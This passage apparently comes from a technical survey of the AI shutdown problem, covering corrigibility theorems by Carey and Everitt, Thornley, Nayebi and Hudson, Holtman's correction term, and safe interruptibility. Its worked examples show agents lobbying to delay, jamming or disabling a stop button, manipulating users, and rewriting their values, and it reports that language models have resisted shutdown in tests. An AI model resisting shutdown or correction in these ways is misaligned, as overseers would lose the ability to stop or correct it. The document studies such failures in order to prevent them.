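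Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent never leaves the person with a negative expected utility. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and by the third condition, always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

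Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of control called *non-obstruction*. Under non-obstruction, if the person's wishes changed without making them less vigilant, they would still do at least as well as by shutting the agent down. An agent can be useful without giving the person this control. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still stops whenever the user would want it to. If the user came to care about being obeyed, the chatbot would behave the same way and leave them worse off than if it had shut down.

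These conditions don't exclude all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall.

Carey and Everitt then examine utility indifference in its 2015 form, which conditions on nobody pressing the button. They prove that it makes the agent cautious, vigilance-preserving and obedient in a weaker sense, in which the agent complies with every request that can actually arise under its policy. The proof needs four assumptions:

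1. If the agent's first action is the best one for R_N given that no request comes, the person remains vigilant.
2. After any such action, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Shutting down never leaves the person with an expected utility below zero.

Assumptions 1 and 2 already include much of what people wanted the design to provide. Assumption 2 fails if the agent has built an assembly line that can't be stopped. Assumption 1 fails if, for example, a confusing display leads the factory's owners to overlook readings that should make them press the button. The agent would make one fewer car if it repaired the display, and the repair would gain it nothing under R_N.

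Carey and Everitt use separate examples to demonstrate failures of indifference. The theorem itself doesn't prove that indifference fails whenever one of these assumptions is false, and it doesn't cover Holtman's correction term. That term doesn't condition on the absence of a button press, so it has no obvious need for the third assumption. Holtman's penalty for a low V_S gives some support to the second assumption, but nothing in his design gives the agent a reason to keep people vigilant.

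*Causal indifference*, a variant that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, handles sub-agents better. Like the proposal that fixes people's wishes in two imagined worlds, it adds the agent's shutdown score in one world to its normal score in the other, but it fixes the shutdown request instead of the wishes. The agent has no reason to influence the request, but it does have a reason to prepare for shutdown. If it would lose 1,000 points by failing to shut down in the world with a request, it won't build an unstoppable production line that earns 200 extra points in the world without one.

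For this agent, Carey and Everitt prove full shutdown instructability, replacing the second assumption with the much weaker one that some obedient policy exists. They must still assume that the agent's best policy is cautious and keeps the person vigilant. Causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform people properly.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm in which the agent maximises its reward only among policies that satisfy all three conditions. If such a policy exists, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. However, vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the two conditions by other means, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the person, tools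 that detect lying, and penalties for effects that are hard to reverse. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because their theorem requires the person to be vigilant with probability one.

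## Impossibility theorems and other formal guarantees

Holtman's proofs concern agents he designed. Other researchers have proved results about whole classes of agents, including some that don't maximise expected utility. These results help explain why a difference of a tenth of a car can be enough to make the corrected agent interfere with its button.

### From a preference to a press

In 2024, Elliott Thornley published three theorems on the shutdown problem, written for philosophers and decision theorists. He imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press, but not what follows a press or its absence. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the future without one, and reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the future with one. The theorem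 has six conditions:

- **Option set independence:** The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- **Backward induction:** The agent predicts what it would do at the next step after each possible action, and judges its actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** If two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it values them equally.
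- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** The agent doesn't care if probability moves from one prospect to another that it values equally.
- **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Better chances:** If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Under the third and fourth conditions, the future without a press is equally good whichever of the three actions is taken, and the same is true of the future with a press. The actions then differ only in how likely they make each future, so "better chances" determines which is preferred.

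This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures. But Thornley also proves that useful agents will often have a preference if they meet a further condition, *completeness*, which requires an agent, for any two prospects, either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent. For example, an agent that tries to discover facts might find 0 to 5 of them in a short run or 0 to 5 in a long run. If it were indifferent between a short run with three facts and each of two long runs, one with three facts and one with four, it would have to be indifferent between the long runs too, but it prefers the one with four. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

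Thornley's remaining theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day without any facts makes no difference to it. It will then give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding tomorrow's 101. Since an impatient agent isn't much use for long projects, Thornley sees a trade-off between usefulness and safe shutdown.

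### A tie that one car can break

In the factory that never closes, the corrected agent values the futures with and without a press at 200 each, so under Thornley's theorem it has no reason to try to prevent or cause a press. Now suppose a customer will donate one petrol car, worth 2, if the button is still up at the next step. Suppose also that the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press and 90% if it tries to cause one.

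| Action | Value without the donation | Value with the donation |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the button alone | 200 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 202 = 201 |
| tries to prevent the press | 200 | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 202 = 201.8 |
| tries to cause the press | 200 | 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 202 = 200.2 |

The agent tries to prevent the press. The correction term doesn't cancel the donation, because V_N(x) starts from a state in which the button is already down and the customer has kept the car.

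Exact indifference is this fragile because an agent with complete preferences ranks every future on a single scale, so anything that changes the value of only one of two equally ranked futures creates a preference between them. The first theorem implies that the agent then acts on that preference.

Thornley writes that Armstrong's 2015 agents violate option set independence. Holtman's correction has a similar feature, because V_N(x) depends on what an R_N agent could still do from state x. The same run of cars can therefore earn a different total in a factory with better opportunities for making petrol cars. Within a fixed world, however, every run has a fixed total, so the agent meets the condition. Its protection there comes from the tie, which the donation removes.

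### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that can persist even when one option is slightly improved. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will prefer whichever one gets a fourth dollar. But someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown may still be unable to choose if the clown's salary goes up slightly.

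Thornley proposes agents with *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a complete run, and its length is the time until shutdown. If we treat the factory's button as a shutdown button, a POST agent prefers making 60 cars to making 59 when the button is pressed at the end of step 6 in both runs. But it has no preference between a run that ends after step 6 and one that ends after step 7, however many cars it makes in either. Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so an agent with no preference between two options will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. He also argues that such an agent can avoid a series of actions that leaves it worse off by its own standards, which answers a common objection to incomplete preferences.

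Real actions usually leave the time of shutdown uncertain, so POST alone isn't enough. Thornley adds *timestep dominance*, under which the agent prefers one action to another if the first does at least as well for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one. In his example, blocking the button lowers the agent's utility by one unit now but makes a later shutdown more likely.

| | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button |
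|---|---|---|
| total if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| total if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because 1.8 is more than 1.2. An agent that follows timestep dominance compares the totals row by row and does not block it, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

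The offer of a donated car also wouldn't lead this agent to prevent the press, as long as doing so lowers its utility at least slightly. If the button stays up, the agent gets the donation whether or not it tried to prevent the press, so the donation doesn't affect its choice, even if it is a million cars. The corrected agent, by contrast, leaves the button alone only if it would lose more utility by interfering than it would gain.

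But the principle doesn't always prevent interference. If interfering doesn't change the agent's output, neither action dominates, and the agent might do either. If interfering adds a tenth of a car to the current step's output, as in one of Holtman's simulations, the agent does better by interfering no matter when shutdown happens, so timestep dominance requires it to interfere. Designers would therefore still need to make sure that tampering with the button reduces the agent's output, although a very small reduction would be enough.

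### Sane bets

In 2023, a contributor to an online forum proved that two desirable conditions on a shutdown agent are incompatible.

- **Sane pure bets:** If two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference:** If one action gives a higher expected U than another when a press comes, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

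The second condition is meant to stop the agent from giving up utility to change the probability of a press. Under weak indifference, the agent rejects an action that is worse both with and without a press, even if the action makes the better case more likely.

The proof replaces the shutdown button with a war between Northland and Southland. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on who will win, and a correct bet pays 1. The courier is so good at persuading kings to surrender that the country he visits has only a 10% chance of victory. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

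| Destination and bet | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, on Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland, on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland, on Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland, on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The first two actions give Northland the same chance of winning, so sane pure bets ranks the second above the first. The third is better than the second whoever wins, so weak indifference ranks it higher. By the same reasoning, the fourth ranks above the third and the first above the fourth, so the agent's preferences form a cycle. The paper shows how to build such a cycle for any utility function that doesn't give every outcome the same score.

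The 2015 compensation satisfies weak indifference but leads the agent to accept bad bets. Suppose the agent is offered a bet that gains it one extra petrol car if nobody presses the button and loses it ten if somebody does. The agent counts only the case without a press, so its value rises from 200 to 202 and it accepts the bet however likely a press is. If the probability of a press is 0.5, the corrected agent values the bet at 0.5 × 202 + 0.5 × 180 = 191 and refuses.

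The corrected agent violates weak indifference instead. Before the press it acts like an R_N agent, so in a version of the courier example with a press in place of a victory, it would choose one of the actions worth 0.8. It would pay the courier's fee to bet on an outcome that it had itself made likely. It always meets the condition on bets if U is the normal reward in the future it imagines, where it keeps R_N, but it doesn't if U counts the cars that the factory really makes. For example, its useless petrol upgrade just before a press that is certain to happen wastes ten cars without changing the probability of the press.

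One reader of the proof doubted that anyone should want sane pure bets. Suppose an AI tasked with making people more intelligent can either run careful trials or release a virus that works faster but also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. The chance of a press is practically zero either way, so the condition favours the virus. The corrected agent would also choose the virus if R_N rewarded faster results. The objection is a good one because the condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on whether the AI has removed people's wish to press.

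Another reader suggested tossing a coin between the two actions worth 0.8, which would give each country an even chance. This also works only if the two actions are worth exactly the same, and even a slight difference would break the tie. The author concluded that a good design would have to break at least one of the conditions, preferably in ways whose drawbacks people can predict and limit.

### How much difficulty the theorems establish

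Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but disputes its use as evidence of existential risk. That use requires the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad considers only those circumstances and drops the requirement that the agent not cause a shutdown request, since it might be good for an agent heading for catastrophe to encourage one.

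Thorstad disputes only one of Thornley's six conditions, indifference to attempted button manipulation, although he notes that some philosophers reject several of the others. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which people can make that request, and argues that this changes two things.

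A request to stop can change the agent's beliefs. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could end very badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now want to shut down. This is compatible with Thornley's condition. The request can also change the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that respects people's wishes will see a difference between complying and blocking the button after they have asked it to stop, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent violates the condition.

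Both replies work only if the agent already cares about people or their wishes, and the factory agent doesn't. A button press gives it no information about how to make more petrol cars, and R_N doesn't reward obedience. Thorstad recognises that somebody could defend the theorem's relevance by assuming such indifference, but he wants that assumption stated and supported. Thornley's argument that nobody knows how to make an agent *always* do what people want doesn't support it, because an imperfectly obedient agent might still stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorem to existential risk, but it is less relevant to designers who want a button that works even if they got R_N badly wrong.

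Thorstad makes a similar objection to *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Their theorem concerns a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to other states that it never encountered in training. Suppose its learned reward function gives a one-time reward of 10 for shutting down and a reward of 4 for each visit to a state it can keep revisiting. If all the visits together are worth two visits after discounting, shutdown is worth 10 and revisiting is worth 8, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 4 and revisiting worth 20, so the agent stays on.

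Training can't distinguish between the two functions if it included neither state. Thorstad points out that the conclusion about likely behaviour also depends on the agent being equally likely to learn either function. He finds this implausible, because trained systems apply general features to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either.

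He also thinks that fear of shutdown resistance has led researchers to give up too much performance for safety. His example is a method that trains POST agents to be *neutral*, which means choosing as evenly as possible between the available lengths of a run. With two lengths, a neutral agent chooses each half the time. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short run or, by pressing a button that delays shutdown, 100 coins in a long one. It will average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent will take the long run and collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

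The method's developers know about this loss. It is hard to avoid, because an agent that chose the longer run for its extra coins would have the motive for delaying shutdown that the training is supposed to remove. Thorstad asks whether that motive is dangerous enough to justify the loss, and a theorem about preferences can't show whether it is.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't try to make the agent indifferent. The agent gets points for leaving people in control, and the designers make those points worth more than anything it could gain from its task. In each round of Nayebi's model, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It receives five scores:

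| Rank | Score | How the agent earns or loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| 2 | switch access | 0 if its expectation that the off switch works stays the same, down to −1 if that changes |
| 3 | truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | low impact | 0 if it leaves a list of other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 if not |
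| 5 | task | from −B to B |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With α₁ to α₅ as the weights, Nayebi requires α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 and

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c|) α₅

where |c|, between 0 and 1, sets how large an impact penalty the proof can rely on. If B is 1 and |c| is ½, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 will do. Acting without approval costs the agent 20 points in deference. The most it could gain is 12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 19 in total.

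Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent waits for approval, preserves access to the off switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and maximises its task score only within those limits. The proof doesn't assume that the person is rational. An agent can meet the requirements for corrigibility and still do harm, so Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to show that people also benefit on average.

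This agent is designed to violate Thornley's condition on button manipulation. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to manipulation, because it might be too weak or might cover only the kinds of manipulation seen in training. Nayebi's weights make the aversion strong enough if the task score has a limit, but they don't define what counts as manipulation, which is hard to do because even an entirely true message can frighten somebody away from the switch.

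The limit B is necessary because the weights are ordinary numbers, so without it a large enough task score could outweigh all the others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses non-Archimedean scales, on which no amount of a lower good can make up for the loss of a higher one. The paper attaches a shutdown instruction to every act and requires that preferences about the task and about shutdown not depend on each other.

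Nayebi also allows for errors. In the single-round model, the probability of a safety failure is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy a condition, ε_ctrl is the most the agent loses by planning imperfectly, and ε_model is the error in its learned total score. The example weights give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05 = 16%. The abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, but the theorem limits the largest error over every possible history. A trained system can be accurate on average and still make a large mistake in a rare situation, such as its first real chance to disable a switch.

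### The guarantee over many rounds

For longer runs, Nayebi's theorem requires every margin Δ to be larger than

2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) / (1 − γ)

This condition is severe because it can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. The margin Δ₃ is always smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always larger than 4α₄, so 8γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1. An agent with such a low discount factor would rather make ten cars now than 90 in the next step. It would also choose Thornley's 50 facts today over 101 tomorrow, so by Thornley's standard it isn't patient enough to be useful. No choice of weights can raise this limit, although Nayebi suggests finding ways to widen the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1.

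The error bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.1 and ten rounds, it includes a factor of about 1.1 billion, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful. Tětek and colleagues found the same kind of growth in agents that modify themselves. The guarantee of a net benefit to people is weaker still, because it requires the agent's worst average task score to be at least B, the highest score possible, and even then allows no error.

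None of this shows that the agent would behave badly over many rounds. But the single-round theorem is the much stronger result, and it doesn't cover successors or sub-agents.

### When somebody rewrites the values

The theorem for many rounds assumes that every sub-agent inherits the five scores exactly. Nayebi would build the scores permanently into the main agent and copy them into each new sub-agent. This assumption plays the same role as Holtman's condition C1, that the agent's reward function never changes.

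Nayebi's opening result states that no single reward function can meet all five requirements from Soares and colleagues in every world of a certain class. In those worlds, the agent can replace its future rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one. An agent that maximises the rewards it receives has an incentive to do this, but Holtman's agent doesn't, because it scores the future with its present reward function. Nayebi's agent adds its five scores into a single number and maximises the discounted sum, so separating the scores doesn't by itself remove the incentive, and the built-in values have to rule out the replacement.

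Nayebi proves that if an attacker changes an agent's values, no general test can tell whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that does nothing until the program finishes and then breaks the rules. A test that worked for every agent would therefore also reveal whether any given program will finish, and Turing proved that no such test exists. People can still check a particular agent, especially a simple one. Nayebi also proves that a check limited to a fixed number of steps is feasible and can keep the agent's code and data private, but an agent that misbehaves only after the last step checked would pass.

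Nayebi's February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent some reason to keep its values by adding "the value set is unchanged" to the goals behind the low-impact score. If there are two such goals, an agent that changes its values loses half of α₄, or 2.5 points with the weights above. It could gain at most 2 points from its task in that round. A bribe like the Bribal Cat's would therefore fail within a single round. Under Holtman's penalty, the Cat could still succeed by offering more cars, because he set no limit on the number.

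However, the score penalises any difference, in either direction, between what happens after the agent acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. If an intruder is about to rewrite the agent's values, doing nothing would mean losing them, so the agent loses points for stopping the intruder. As written, the switch-access score has the same flaw, because repairing a broken off switch also changes whether the switch works. Nayebi's framework therefore still needs something like C1, and people would have to secure the values from outside.

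## From exact planners to trained systems

The proofs about the correction term all assume an agent with an explicit reward function, a usable model of the world, and exact values for two hypothetical agents. A trained system may have none of these. Developers adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and the resulting network need not contain a stored R_N or a separate model to plan with. Even when designers have R_N, R_S and a model, they still need V_N(x) and V_S(x), which are what the two hypothetical agents would earn over their whole future. In a complicated world, a computer can only estimate these values.

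### A correction that is 10% too small

Suppose the agent in the factory that never closes calculates a correction of 90 instead of 100. Its future at the moment of the press is then worth 190, compared with 200 if nobody presses the button. Whether it lobbies depends on how much delay it can get for one car. These are its options in the last step before the press:

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| build 10 petrol cars | 20 + 0.9 × 190 = 191 |
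| build 9 and delay the press by one step | 18 + 0.9 × 191 = 189.9 |
| build 9 and delay the press by two steps | 18 + 0.9 × 191.9 = 190.7 |
| build 9 and delay the press by three steps | 18 + 0.9 × 192.7 = 191.4 |
| build 9 and disable the button for good | 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198 |

Lobbying is worthwhile for the agent if giving up one car delays the button press by at least three steps. The agent would give up as many as four cars to disable the button for good. If the correction is instead 10% too large, the press is worth 210, and the agent will give up a car to bring it forward by at least three steps. If one car is enough to disable the button, the agent has a reason to do so once the correction falls short by more than about 2%.

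Small errors in the two values can produce a proportionally larger error in the correction, because the correction is the difference between them. If the agent puts V_N(x) at 190 instead of 200, a 5% error, the correction falls from 100 to 90, a 10% error. This does no harm if the agent also values the future without a press at 190, because it then values both futures equally. The danger is inconsistent estimates, which are likely if separately trained networks supply them.

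Holtman's simulation with 90% of the correction, in which the agent lobbied twice, shows that an agent can lobby when the correction falls short. He reduced the correction on purpose, so the run doesn't model estimation error. The shortfall is also larger there because the factory has a second petrol line. If that factory never closed, delaying the 32-point loss from a button press by one step would be worth about 2.9 points, more than the car the agent gives up to do it.

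Errors that are small on average can still matter, because a maximiser looks for the actions with the highest estimated value. Holtman warns that a powerful agent with an imperfect world model has an incentive to find and exploit prediction noise where the model is weak. He thinks such an agent must estimate how uncertain each prediction is and penalise actions whose results are very uncertain. The correction term gives the agent another estimate to exploit. If the agent overrates V_N by 30 points in some odd state of the factory, a press in that state looks worth 230, so the agent has a reason to bring about both the state and the press.

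### Errors in a learned planning world

An agent that plans in a world where the button has no effect doesn't need the correction, but it still needs L, its learned prediction of how the world responds to actions. Holtman lists two ways learning could defeat the interlocks even if the agent has no incentive to remove them. L might be wrong in a way that makes the best action in the planning world damage an interlock in the real one, or the agent might damage an interlock while exploring.

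Many learning agents explore by occasionally taking a random action, so that their records eventually cover every way the world can behave. A random movement of a robot arm could smash the stop button, and the agent would not have evaluated that movement in its planning world. Holtman suggests switching off fully random exploration whenever something has entered the safety zone around the agent's computer. A stop button elsewhere in the factory would need its own safety zone.

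Without exploration, however, L may misattribute the effects of actions. Holtman's plainest example is a giant lookup table that stores the state that came next for every step in the agent's records, and so matches them perfectly without using the agent's action. In another example, L contains a model of the agent's own computer, perhaps pieced together from design documents on the internet. L then predicts that the modelled computer moves the machines, whatever action the planner is considering.

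Neither version of L meets Holtman's standard for reasonable learning, which covers every combination of state and action, not just the recorded ones. But no one can detect the fault from the records alone. Holtman relies on the learning system to favor compact predictors, which usually rules out such models if the records are extensive and include random actions.

The stop button is a hard case because the interlock agent does nothing after a press, so its records contain no attempts to build cars with the button down. Those records fit the rule "building works as before" and the rule "no cars get built while the button is down" equally well. If L contains the second rule, the agent lobbies to delay the press, even though its designers left the interlock out of the planning world.

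The real agent can't fill this gap by exploring more, since it doesn't explore once it has been stopped. Holtman allows an agent to start with records from earlier training runs or a simulator, so designers could include runs in which a disconnected button is pressed and production continues.

Holtman discusses a similar gap in his design for an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions about the future. An oracle designed to be right might choose an answer that comes true because people read it. Holtman's oracle instead picks the answer that would be most accurate if people saw a blank screen, but they always see an answer. An earlier design dealt with this by blanking the real screen at random. Holtman suggests that the oracle could also learn from occasions when people asked about something unrelated, because those answers gave them as little information about the present question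 as a blank screen would.

He doesn't expect any technique to eliminate these risks, so he wants powerful agents to have several safety mechanisms that are unlikely to fail together.

Holtman considers *model-based* learners the natural place to implement counterfactual planning. They learn to predict what happens next and use the predictions to plan, so a designer can change the world an existing system plans in. A *model-free* learner has no such world to change. A designer could in theory train it with a reward function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the design prescribes, but Holtman thinks this might take impractically long. He prefers to adapt the learner itself, which he calls very straightforward for the agent with interlocks, though he doesn't give the details. Earlier research on interruptions suggests how this adaptation might work.

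### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn while a person sometimes overrides their actions with a red button. If the overrides reduce the agent's reward, it may eventually learn to disable the button.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with some probability, which can rise towards 1 as long as the agent still gets enough chances to learn. The agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns a policy that would collect as much reward as possible in the long run without interruptions.

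Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(x, a) of the utility the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x. After moving to state y, they adjust this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: R(x, y) + γ · max_b Q(y, b)
- Sarsa: R(x, y) + γ · Q(y, b), where b is the action the agent actually takes in y

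Suppose the factory runs for two steps, and half of the time an operator makes the agent do nothing in the second step. The agent can keep the operator away by giving up one car in each step.

| Learning rule | Estimate for ten cars a step, with interruptions | Estimate for nine cars a step, without interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | 18 + 0.9 × 18 = 34.2 |
| Sarsa | 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29 | 18 + 0.9 × 18 = 34.2 |

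Sarsa counts the steps in which the operator made the agent do nothing, so the agent learns to keep the operator away. Q-learning always uses the best action available in y, even if the operator prevented the agent from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, given suitable exploration, and that Sarsa can easily be made so. In the example, Sarsa would only need to use the action that the agent would have taken without the operator.

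Both the Q-learner and the interlock agent value the next state as if they will be free to act in it. But the interlock agent can predict a press it has never experienced and still gain nothing by preventing it. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. Its guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't cover a new reward function or the machines an agent builds.

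It also depends on the interruption replacing the agent's action and changing nothing else. If the operator instead cuts the power, so that no action in the second step can produce a car, even the best action is worth 0 half of the time. Q-learning's estimate for ten cars then falls to 29, and the agent learns to keep the operator away. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) makes the related criticism that the approach requires a state space that excludes the agent and the shutdown signals.

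### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts *updates*, meaning changes of goal or shutdown requests that people send through an approved channel. The method has four parts:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on blocking updates in some other way.
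2. The agent's reward for an action is a prediction of the utility it would get under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates. It gets this reward even if it accepts them.
3. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
4. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent maximises only its reward for the present step.

With Q_N as the prediction under the original goal, the new reward is

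Q_N(x, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q_N(x, a with refusal) if it refuses

In the factory that never closes, suppose people will tell the agent to switch to electric cars at the end of this step. The agent can permanently jam their signal by giving up one car. Let δ be 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| build 10 cars and refuse | 20 + 180 = 200 | 200 |
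| build 9, jam the signal and refuse | 18 + 180 = 198 | 198 |
| build 9, jam the signal and accept | 18 + 180 = 198 | 199 |
| build 10 cars and accept | 20 + 90 = 110 | 201 |

The original and new agents both build ten cars, but only the new agent accepts the update. It still invests for the future because the prediction of 180 covers all the later steps. Like V_N, this prediction describes a future in which the agent keeps its old goal.

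Hudson's agent doesn't have to subtract a shutdown value. It uses the same prediction whether it accepts or refuses an update, so no error in the prediction can cancel the bonus for accepting. An error can still affect its other actions. In the example, if the agent overrates jamming by more than 2 points, it will jam the signal, and the updates it would have accepted will never arrive.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were certain to survive every update. Until people first request an update, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as an agent that can refuse updates. The original goal must not reward the agent for having a particular goal stored. The performance result also requires the world to respond the same way to agents with different goals, a condition similar to Holtman's C3. Other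 results show that the agent will let people interrupt an action halfway through, and that it has no incentive to tamper with its goal, because it gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

The proofs are short and, as Hudson acknowledges, largely follow from the definitions. They leave some familiar gaps. If jamming the signal doesn't lower the agent's utility, the agent may do it, so Hudson wants jamming to lower it at least slightly. If jamming gained the agent a tenth of a car, the agent would earn 201.2 by jamming and accepting, and 201 by leaving the signal alone. For sub-agents, Hudson adds a penalty large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by building one that isn't corrigible. But this requires a list of the actions that create such sub-agents, and Hudson doesn't offer a general definition.

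Hudson argues that earlier proposals either don't work for many goals or reduce performance too much. Hudson criticizes Holtman's correction term for also needing a world without the agent or the shutdown signals, but this criticism doesn't fit Holtman's 2019 model, whose states include both the stored reward function and the button. Hudson also objects that Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

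### Tests on trained agents

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in gridworlds. Each network has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts rewards. The critic has to predict what would happen if the agent refused an update, but an agent that learns to accept updates will provide few examples of refusal. Hudson therefore uses the steps in which no update arrives, since accepting and refusing then have the same result. Early in training, an agent that chooses to accept can also be made to refuse some of the time.

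In one test, the agent has to reach a target by crossing two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represents an approved channel, whose requests the agent can refuse, and the other represents an unapproved channel. The agent can disable either tile by pressing a button, and Hudson wants it to disable only the unapproved one. The table gives the results of 64 training runs per method for the version where both tiles start active.

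| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's transformation | 89% | 3% |
| bonus of 128 for accepting | 9% | 11% |
| bonus of 2 for accepting | 6% | 11% |
| no bonus | 6% | 11% |
| agent unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |

The 89% is close to the maximum because the tile sends a request only 90% of the time. In the last row, most of the agents that could not refuse a request learned to prevent it from being sent, which supports the argument of Soares and colleagues against simply forbidding resistance.

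An agent that maximised its reward would accept shutdown for the bonus of 128, since reaching the target earns only 32, but few agents learned to do so. All five methods began with practice runs in which the agent refused shutdown, and later training often failed to undo this. The experiment therefore shows that agents learn to accept shutdown more readily with Hudson's reward under this training procedure, but not what fully trained agents would do with a large bonus.

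In a second gridworld, agents picked fruit and could receive an update when they picked unripe fruit under supervision. When fruit was plentiful, agents accepted 96% of updates with the large bonus and 98% with Hudson's method. When fruit was scarce, the rates fell to 74% and 95%. Agents that could not refuse updates mostly avoided the supervised fruit.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their instructions, and they made far fewer attempts to avoid shutdown. This shows that the models could follow the description, but not that training with the new reward would make them accept shutdown without the description. Hudson leaves that question to further experiments. Hudson argues that such training should help even if a network isn't maximising anything, because accepting an update always earns more reward than refusing it. That is a good reason to expect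 acceptance in situations like those in training, but a weaker one in unfamiliar situations.

Hudson notes that some language models have resisted shutdown in tests since 2025. Holtman's proofs concern agents that maximise a reward function with an exact correction term. Ordinary language models aren't built that way, so their resistance neither confirms nor refutes the proofs. It also doesn't show that the models maximise expected utility, since they could have picked up the behaviour from stories in their training data. A model that accepted shutdown would confirm the proofs only if somebody could show that it did so because it was making something close to the calculation the proofs describe.
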